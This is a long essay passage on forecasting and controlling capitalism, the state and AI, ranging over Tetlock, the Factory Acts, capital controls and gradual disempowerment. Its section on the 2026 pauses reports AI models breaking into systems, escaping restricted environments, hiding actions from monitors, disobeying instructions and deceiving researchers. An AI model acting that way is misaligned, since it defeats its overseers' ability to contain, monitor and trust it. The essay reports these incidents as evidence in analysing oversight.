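Forecasts can also fail when nobody reacts to them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how well researchers can predict what happens to particular families.

The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had visited their families for years and asked about income, health, marriage, discipline and much else. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six things about the family when the child was 15:

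- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it suffered
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

For half of the families, the teams could also see the answers, which they used to build their models. The organisers then scored the models on families whose answers the teams had never seen:

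R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from guessing the average)

Suppose three children have grades of 2, 3 and 4, which average 3. Guessing 3 for everyone gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. A model that predicts 2.5, 3 and 3.5 has squared errors of 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5. Its R² is therefore 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect model.

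The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if one guessed the average for everyone, and at 0.05 it is 2 or 3% smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well and beat many of the entries. The variables were the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome.

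The entries' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. The eviction predictions had large errors for the families who had been evicted, who are the people a city might want to use a forecast to help.

The teams worked in 2017, so their result doesn't show what a 2026 AI system could do with the same data. But their many different methods mostly failed on the same families. This suggests that the data lacked something important, because if the only problem had been technique, the methods should have failed on different families. For example, a child's grades may depend on a teacher she meets at 13, which an interview at nine could not have recorded.

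Salganik and colleagues warn that other outcomes, groups and time spans may be more predictable. Totals are often more predictable than individual cases. A city may know roughly how many families its landlords will evict next year without knowing which ones, because one family's bad luck offsets another's good luck. Totals are less predictable when people copy or react to one another, as in a bank run, because their errors then add up.

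### Tetlock's superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's early results were also discouraging. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that the forecasts were little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

He and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then entered a tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on questions such as whether a particular leader would leave office by a certain date. Such forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.2², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

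Tetlock and Mellers called the best 2% of volunteers superforecasters. If their success had been luck, only about 2% of them would have made the top group again the following year, but about 70% did. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

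In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier research fell towards chance about five years out. Experts may be able to predict some slow-moving matters further ahead. A 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

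These findings are compatible with the Fragile Families result. Superforecasters mostly answered questions about the coming months and could update their forecasts as news came in, whereas the Fragile Families teams had to predict outcomes six years ahead from a fixed set of data. Neither result supports confident forecasts about capital or the state fifty years from now.

### Forecasting AI

AI progress has been hard to forecast even over short periods. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, expected AI systems to score 14% on a coding benchmark in 2026, but the systems scored 33%. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous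 open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on one of these problems, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

The post offers two explanations for why the forecasts were too low. Forecasters may have made one large mistake that affected every question, because AI abilities tend to rise together. Or their usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before and adjusts a little, may be wrong for a technology without close precedents. Only the second explanation gives a reason to expect the next forecasts to be too low as well.

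Yet on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later. This needn't contradict the benchmark results. The question dates from 2020 and requires a single system to do several things, including exploring the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. Developers in 2026 have little reason to train a system for that. Writing the question meant guessing which abilities would later seem important, much as Danto would have expected.

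### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one built by FutureSearch, in which software guides a language model through a long research process. The blogger asked it whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and within five it had put the chance at 7%. It reasoned that several things would all have to go right, including the biology, the funding and people's willingness to use nasal sprays. Four independent requirements, each with a 50% chance, would all be met only about 6% of the time. The question stays open until 2040, so it is hard to say whether 7% was a good answer.

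AI forecasting improved quickly relative to human forecasting during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that humans were still ahead, and projected that AI might pass the site's community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, meaning that it could no longer find a statistically significant difference in their accuracy. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants.

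"Tetlock Among the Machines" (*Telling the Future*, 2026) cautions that tournament wins are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, one of the companies building these systems, so he has little motive to play down their success. The trading records are weaker evidence, because among so many traders a few will get rich by luck alone. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history.

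AI systems have also done best at the forecasts that are least useful for deciding what to do. Tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen, but a government wants to know what will happen if it passes a law. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, they did significantly worse. About a year later, in 2026, the institute's experts thought the systems were still behind the best humans.

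Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead readers about cause and effect. Suppose forecasters say that the economy will probably be weak in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. They might be right only because a weak economy in 2026 helps the opposition win and then lasts another year. Measuring the effect of the election itself would require two histories that differ only in who won. The institute's researchers therefore test AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which a player can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

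### What a far better predictor could foresee

How much forecasting can still improve is unclear. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on films' box office takings. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, suspects that much of the remaining uncertainty is chance. The post objects that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and draft rules to keep matches uncertain. On the post's rough scale, where an average person scores 0 and perfect foresight 100, professional superforecasters score about 35 and the best AI systems about 30. Two of its guesses, based on rough calculations, put the eventual ceiling for AI at 56 and 65.

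More data and computing power would improve predictions of systems like the weather, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. Instruments twice as accurate would extend useful forecasts by two days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate by only about twenty. Popper called regular systems clocks and irregular ones clouds, and suspected that the world contains more clouds than scientists like to admit. A better predictor could forecast a cloud's behaviour further ahead, but it would soon need impossibly accurate measurements.

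Forecasting people who hear the forecast is a different kind of problem. Imagine a radio station that announces each morning how many drivers will use a bridge. If it forecast none, 900 would come, and for every two drivers it adds to the forecast, one stays away:

drivers = 900 − 0.5 × forecast

A station that ignored this reaction would announce 900, and only 450 would come. If it announced 600 instead, 600 would come. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast of this kind exists as long as a slightly different forecast changes people's behaviour only slightly. The forecaster still has to know how they react, and an advanced AI might be much better than people at working that out.

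Now suppose the drivers react abruptly. They all stay at home if the forecast is above 500, and all 900 come if it is 500 or less. Any forecast above 500 is wrong because nobody comes, and any forecast of 500 or less is wrong because 900 do. So no forecaster, however intelligent, can announce a correct number.

The station could keep its forecast secret, but people usually pay for forecasts to act on them. A trader who learns that a £10 share will be worth £12 tomorrow buys it today, and so do her rivals if they have the same forecast, until the price is close to £12 and there is little left to predict. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are among the quickest to buy AI forecasts. Toby Shevlane, who co-founded the forecasting company Mantic, thinks these forecasts probably already have a small effect on markets. Better forecasters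 could therefore make prices harder to predict, at least for anyone whose forecaster is no better than everyone else's.

A predictor that belongs to the world it predicts would also have to predict itself, and faster computing doesn't remove that problem. Popper's fuller proof of his second step, published in 1982, is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. An AI system that tried to forecast next year's discoveries in detail would have to make them this year. A larger machine might predict a smaller one from outside, but another predictor would then be needed for the larger machine. And if AI systems make discoveries faster than people do, they add to the growth of knowledge, which Popper said nobody can foresee.

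Rival predictors also have to predict one another, which makes the calculation larger, as it did for the two mice after the same cheese. But a forecaster can profit without seeing very far. A chess program can't calculate a whole game, but it beats people by searching more moves ahead than they can. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, and told Hürriyet that he is a little scared that Russia or China may have better ones.

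## How people have changed the course of these systems

People can often steer something they can't forecast. A gardener doesn't know where her hedge will put out shoots next year, but she can keep it below the window. To say that people control a capitalist economy, a state or an AI system in this sense is to say that some intervention meets these conditions:

- It moves the outcome in roughly the direction its authors intended, compared with what would have happened without it.
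- The change lasts as long as they need it to.
- They gain more from it than it costs them.

A gardener clipping a hedge meets all of these conditions, because an hour's work keeps the hedge down for a season. She would soon give up if clipping made it grow back overnight.

Who is in control also matters. A mill owner can shorten the working day in his own mill, but a government can shorten it in every mill in the country. Workers acting together can walk out at six o'clock or press the government for a law. A government may control an industry even if its people have little control over the government.

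### The Factory Acts

The chapter on the working day in *Capital* starts with a worker who needs six hours to produce the value of his own wage. If he works seven hours, his employer gets one hour of extra labour, and if he works 12, the employer gets six. The employer has paid for the day, so he wants it to be long. Workers have to eat and sleep, but this limit is loose, and Marx mentions working days of 8 to 18 hours. The worker can object that if the mill wears him out in 10 years instead of 30, he is selling three days' strength for one day's pay. Marx thinks both are right by the rules of buying and selling, and that "between equal rights force decides".

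The tendency to lengthen the working day is a fairer test of the departure claim than the rate of profit, because Marx derives it from the wage bargain before looking at what happened to hours. The tendency persisted even in the slump of 1857–58. The factory inspector Leonard Horner reported that owners in his district had given up 122 mills and that another 143 stood idle, yet people elsewhere in the district were still working beyond the legal hours.

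Pressure for the Factory Act of 1847 came from several groups. Mill workers in the north of England had campaigned for a ten-hour day since the 1830s, and the Chartists, who wanted votes for working men, were alarming Parliament. Many Tory landowners took the workers' side after 1846, when the manufacturers helped to abolish the tariffs that kept corn prices up. John Fielden, who introduced the successful bill, was a cotton manufacturer himself. The Act didn't cover men. It limited women, and young people aged 13 to 18, to 11 hours a day from July 1847 and 10 from May 1848, and few mills could run for long without them.

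Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 without paying anyone to enforce them. In 1833 it created posts for four inspectors, who answered to the Home Secretary and published their findings every six months. After 1848 many owners tried to thwart the inspectors with relays, sending workers in and out at different times over a 15-hour day so that nobody could tell how long each had worked. Magistrates disagreed about whether this was legal, and early in 1850 a court ruled that it was.

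Parliament then agreed on a compromise that raised the legal week from 58 hours to 60 but required weekday work to fall between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals. Inspectors could now detect violations by checking the time. Some owners still added a quarter of an hour of work at each end of the day and cut a few minutes from each meal. The inspectors calculated that this came to 5 hours and 40 minutes a week, or 27 working days a year. Such small violations were hard to prove, and an owner who lost in court had often still made a profit.

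The limit also affected machinery in a way that few of its supporters had planned. Owners who couldn't lengthen the day had more reason to speed up the work, which Marx discusses under the heading "Intensification of Labour". They ran the spindles faster and gave each worker more of them to mind. Robert Gardner, who owned two large mills in Preston, cut the day from 12 hours to 11 in 1844, before the law required it. After about a year he was getting the same output for the same cost, and his workers earned as much as before, so they must have been producing about 9% more in each hour. The Acts gave workers their evenings, but they also added to the pressure to raise productivity that Postone describes as a treadmill.

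Some economic historians doubt that the Factory Acts achieved much. Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that child labour in the textile mills was already declining because of new machinery and rising incomes. Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act suited the owners of big steam-powered mills, since their water-powered rivals needed long days to make up for time lost when rivers ran low. Both objections concern the early restrictions on children more than the ten-hour limit.

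Marx raises a different doubt when he compares the Factory Acts to the guano that farmers were spreading on exhausted fields. If the mills were using up the workers they depended on, Parliament may in effect have acted on capital's behalf by limiting the harm its owners were doing. But most of the owners fought the limit on working hours for years, and the people who had asked for a shorter day got one. The limit lasted, and in 1874 Parliament cut the working week again, to 56½ hours. People acting together exercised this control through the government.

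### Capital controls under Bretton Woods

Money is easier to move than a mill. In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to plan the post-war monetary system. Under their agreement, governments would fix their currencies against the dollar, and the United States would exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. The agreement also let each government restrict movements of capital across its borders. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, told the House of Lords that such controls had once been heresy.

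Suppose a saver can earn 3% in London and 5% in New York, and the pound is fixed at $2.80. She sells her pounds for dollars, and so do many others. To keep the pound at $2.80, the Bank of England has to sell dollars from its reserves, which eventually run out. It can stop the outflow by raising interest rates to 5%, which makes mortgages more expensive and puts some people out of work, or it can let the pound fall. With capital controls, it can refuse to sell her the dollars. A government can't fix its exchange rate, let capital move freely and set its own interest rate all at once, a constraint economists call the trilemma.

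Under Britain's Exchange Control Act of 1947, residents needed permission to buy foreign currency and had to sell any they earned to an authorised bank. In the late 1960s, a British family going to Spain could take only £50 each in foreign money. The controls let the government keep interest rates low, which supported employment and made its debts cheaper. British public debt fell from about two and a half times national income after the war to about half of it by the mid-1970s. Economic growth caused much of the fall, but so did inflation, at the expense of savers. Someone who earned 3% on a government bond while prices rose by 5% lost about 2% a year in real terms, and the controls made it hard to move the money abroad.

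Trade gave people a way round capital controls. From the end of 1958 the main European countries let foreigners convert what they earned from trade into other currencies. A firm that owed $1 million in June and expected the pound to fall could pay in March. A firm that wanted money abroad could pay its foreign partner $100 for goods worth $80, leaving $20 there. Banks in London had begun taking deposits and making loans in dollars, beyond the reach of American rules, and the Bank of England allowed this because it brought business to the City. When the United States taxed its residents' purchases of foreign securities from 1963, foreign borrowers raised their dollars in London.

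In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and by 1973 the main currencies were floating. The United States dropped its capital controls in 1974, and Britain followed in 1979. The political scientist Eric Helleiner argues in *States and the Reemergence of Global Finance* (1994) that governments chose much of this, partly because each wanted the financial business for itself. Later events support him. Malaysia brought controls back in 1998, and Iceland kept its own for more than eight years after its banks failed in 2008. Controls can still work, but a government that imposes them alone may lose business to its neighbours.

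### What investors can do without organising

Britain's controls limited a power that investors can exert without coordinating. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom noted that governments leave most decisions about jobs and production to business and can't order it to invest. *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, an essay by the sociologist Fred Block, described the mechanism the same year. Suppose a government announces a law that owners expect to reduce their profits. Each owner puts off building a new plant, only to avoid a loss. Unemployment rises, tax revenue falls and voters blame the government, which drops the law even though no one has bribed or threatened a minister. This is called structural dependence, and if it holds everywhere, elected governments can steer capital only in ways investors accept.

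Investors' distrust seems to have limited what François Mitterrand could do in France. After winning the presidency in 1981, he nationalised the large banks, raised the minimum wage and hired more public employees. Money left the country, imports rose, and the government devalued the franc three times before it turned to austerity in March 1983. Investors' distrust only partly explains this change, because a world recession and high American interest rates also hurt France.

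Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to examine the theory that governments are constrained by their dependence on private investment. They found that the theory is false once a policy is in place, because a government that chooses the right taxes can divide consumption between wage earners and owners in almost any way while investment continues. But the theory may be true while owners expect a policy that has not yet taken effect.

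To see why, suppose an owner has made a profit of 100. She can spend it now, or invest it at 10% and spend the proceeds next year. The government wants to give some of her money to workers, and can tax either the income from her investment or whatever she takes out of the business to spend.

| Tax | If she spends now | If she invests and spends next year | Gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 | 10% |
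| 50% on investment income | 100 | 105 | 5% |
| 50% on spending, in both years | 50 | 55 | 10% |
| 50% on spending, from next year | 100 | 55 | −45% |

The tax on investment income halves her reward for investing, so she will probably invest less. The tax on spending takes far more from her but leaves the reward at 10%, because it falls equally on money she spends now and money she spends later. If the spending tax is announced in advance, as in the last row, she can escape it by spending everything before it starts, and investment may collapse in the meantime. Once the tax is in force, the reward returns to 10%.

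A government could introduce the tax overnight, but a party that has campaigned on it has already warned investors. Mitterrand's Socialists and the Communists published a nationalisation programme in 1972, nine years before they could carry it out. The owner in the example also can't move herself or her money abroad. If she could, even a well-designed tax might drive investment away unless the government had capital controls or an agreement with other countries.

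Some evidence suggests that states depend on capital in practice. In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank (1992) studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that the tax burden on companies tended to fall when business investment was low, especially during economic crises. This fits Block's mechanism, but a government that does not fear investors might also cut taxes in a slump because it thinks this will help.

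Block thought that governments had more freedom during wars and depressions. In a war, state orders keep the factories busy, and in a depression, investors have already stopped investing, so their disapproval does little further harm. Businesses can also be wrong about what they can afford. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior warned that cutting an hour from the working day would wipe out the cotton mills' net profit, because they made all of it in the last hour. Gardner's mills cut that hour seven years later and did no worse. A minister who hears such a warning can't be sure whether it is right, and this uncertainty gives investors some power even when they are wrong.

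### The pauses of 2026

The companies that train the most advanced AI models have also paused their own work at times. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, while it secured its training environments and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones, but it continued other research.

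In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

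The public learned of this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, the day before, METR and Redwood Research announced that an earlier review had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

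OpenAI also cancelled a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. One would need to compare how often the two models overstep their instructions to know whether the delay fixed the problem, but the improvements described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) are mostly about the quality and cost of office work.

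Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. The company also promised, on a trial basis, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, and dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

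### Who decided, and who could have insisted

Executives at the two companies made all these decisions. They were under pressure to be careful, because Google and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their models, and Americans say by a wide margin that AI is moving too fast, according to Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026). They were also under pressure to hurry. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market debut on record. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two days earlier, while seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

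The US government asked AI companies to make safety promises. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding. The lack of legal duties is consistent with structural dependence, but also with a belief that stricter rules would help China.

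The factory inspectors answered to a minister and published their findings. Under the accord, the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines when they met on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. It will be harder to check whether an auditor is competent than whether a company has hired one.

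The pauses are evidence that managers can control the technology, since they stopped training and kept a model they judged unsafe off the market. Writers who call AI an autonomous power have to explain why it could not prevent this. Judged as an exercise of control, OpenAI's September pause went reasonably well, because it exposed flaws that the company could fix and delayed it by only 11 days. Outsiders have not yet established whether the fixes will last.

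But only a few executives hold this control, and it extends only to their own company. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that pauses alone will fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer, so a useful pause would need laboratories in several countries to stop together and let others verify it. Amodei's partial answer is what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that rivals become interested in a responsible practice once they lose recruits to Anthropic because of it. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but a delay is a large sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a lead of three months, six weeks would use up nearly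 half of it.

Amodei wants a law that would bind every developer, with mandatory audits and limits on speed, but he rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". His position is a little like Gardner's in 1844. Gardner showed that a mill could afford a shorter day, but he was free to return to 12 hours until the Act of 1847 removed that choice for him and his rivals. A developer's pause is likewise voluntary until someone outside the firm can require or extend it. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if security isn't good enough by January. But if the company is satisfied and its outside auditor isn't, the accord would not legally oblige it to wait.

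## What happens if the systems stop needing people

Most of the controls that worked were backed by people the system needed. Mill workers could press for a shorter day partly because no mill could spin cotton without them, and kings had to bargain with the merchants who paid for their wars. If machines did the work, those successes might be a poor guide to what people could achieve later.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the strongest case for this worry. They call an economy or a state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they make six claims:

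1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. The systems also rely on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative even when nobody is steering.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken.
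4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. A games company that profits from addiction, for example, could adjust its game to each player's weaknesses.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one spreads. An automated industry can use its profits to shape the laws that govern it.
6. If all the systems drift in this way, people may end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, and eventually unable to feed themselves.

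The argument depends most on the second claim, which two US figures illustrate. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the country's output, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. Both figures describe the same output, first by who buys it and then by who gets paid for producing it. A nurse can buy coffee on her way to work because farmers, hauliers and baristas want her money, and she has money because a hospital wants her work, even if none of them care about her. If the hospital no longer wanted her work, the café would have less reason to serve her, and if she couldn't afford its coffee, her boycott would have no effect.

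Culture works in a similar way. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. Such a belief might last much longer if machines passed it on to one another.

The sixth claim covers two different outcomes. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where the economy is going. In absolute disempowerment, people can't get enough land, energy or food because machines use these resources more profitably.

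### From wages to political voice and back

Suppose a country's annual output is worth 100, of which workers receive 60 in wages. The government taxes wages and profits at 30%, and, for simplicity, ordinary citizens own no shares. Firms then automate, because any firm that keeps its staff will lose customers to a cheaper rival. Output doubles to 200, but total wages fall to 20.

| | Before | After |
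|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 54 |
| Total tax | 30 | 60 |
| Share of tax from wages | 60% | 10% |

The government is now twice as rich and depends much less on its citizens' work. If every worker refused to pay tax, it would lose 10% of its revenue, compared with 60% before. It also has less reason to pay for schools, because educated workers add little to its revenue.

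A generous government might give 40 of its 60 to the citizens. They would have 54 to spend after tax, up from 42. But about three quarters of that would come from the government, which could save 40 by stopping the payments and would risk only the 6 it collects from wages. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. The payments make up for what people no longer get from the economy, but they make people depend on the state just when the state needs them less.

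When citizens try to slow automation down, firms oppose any limit that would cost them money. Firms now supply 90% of the revenue, and a government that already depends on private investment will find them hard to refuse. A general strike would stop very little. If the police and the army are automated too, the government needn't fear the kind of disobedience among its own staff that ended the Soviet Union. Automation therefore continues, wages fall again, and citizens are in a weaker position the next time they try to limit it.

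This example shows only that the government's incentive to listen gets weaker. Citizens who cost the government more than they pay may still be able to vote it out.

This loop can run without anyone wanting the result or any AI system having goals of its own. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside institutions. Human deliberation is slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more of it to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to contest the AI's decisions, which makes the delegation hard to reverse. But each step depends on the one before, so a law that kept human judges hearing appeals, for example, would also help them keep their skills.

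Kulveit and colleagues could be right even if capital and the state aren't agents, as Ramsahoye says, and AI isn't one either, as Farrell and Shalizi say. A machine with no more purpose than a loom would be enough to take away people's influence if it replaced enough of them. In this respect the argument resembles Critch's story, in which companies automate themselves in different orders and end up in the same place. The absence of an agent is still mildly encouraging, because people who want to change course have to overcome only other people's interests, at least while they still have some leverage.

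### Governments that live on oil

No state has ever done without human work, so the nearest evidence comes from states that get most of their income from oil or minerals, which political scientists call rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares them with a future state that gets most of its income from AI. A government that sells oil has an income without having to tax its people's work. It needs wells, a port and guards, but not a well-educated population. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion in the ground, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

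Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop other industries, and people still have to extract it.

Researchers disagree about this "resource curse". The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those relying more on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries may also differ from the others in many other ways. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that becoming more reliant on oil or minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil from foreign companies and began to receive most of the money.

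Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

In their study of autocracies, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar incomes from natural resources per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend oil money on their people when they fear a revolt.

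Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones, and they conclude that democracy is probably necessary. They suggest watching where governments get their money to see whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in Congo. Norway and Congo get nearly the same share from resources but treat their people very differently, so this measure would be a poor warning sign by itself.

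The oil evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Drago and Laine's: income from something other than people's work is dangerous where institutions are already weak. This is good news for established democracies such as Norway, which has stayed democratic despite a large oil income. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources and needs Norwegians to run its schools, courts and army, so its example can't show that democracy would survive if the state no longer needed people at all.

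Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, as evidence about armies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Power then became less concentrated, and economic inequality fell. If this account is right, cheap military robots might reverse that change.

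### Whether capital needs workers

Marxists have traditionally held that capitalism could not exist without human labour. If only labour adds new value, as Marx held, full automation removes the source of profit. The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel concluded in *Late Capitalism* (1972) that capitalism was incompatible with full automation.

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff challenge this answer in *Inhuman Power* (2019). Marx thought that machines only pass on the value it took to make them, while workers can add more value than they cost because they have a general ability to work, which they can apply to any task an employer sets. An AGI would have this ability by definition, so they argue that Marx's own reasoning gives no ground for denying that it could create value too. Capital might then continue with machines as its workers, perhaps without people.

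Suppose that the corn farm from the discussion of Okishio's theorem, after adopting the new method, replaces its five workers with machines. Running and replacing the machines takes 15 sacks a year, the same as the workers' wages. The farm still harvests 100 sacks and has 25 left over. But in Marx's formula, surplus value is now zero because nobody works there, so the rate of profit is also zero.

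Mandel could reply that one automated farm proves nothing, since it can still sell its corn to people who earn wages elsewhere. But if every firm automated, firms could trade with one another. The farm could exchange its 25 sacks with a machine maker that turns corn into fuel, and then plant a larger field. Its wealth would still return as more wealth, which makes it capital whether or not Marx's theory of value is right. The disagreement matters more to anyone who expects automation to bring down capitalism by itself than to the five workers, who have no wages either way.

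Owners might seem safe in such an economy, but Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that they wouldn't be. Pueyo writes from the perspective of degrowth economics, which rejects growth as a goal, and starts from what a firm keeps for reinvestment:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − wear and tear − taxes

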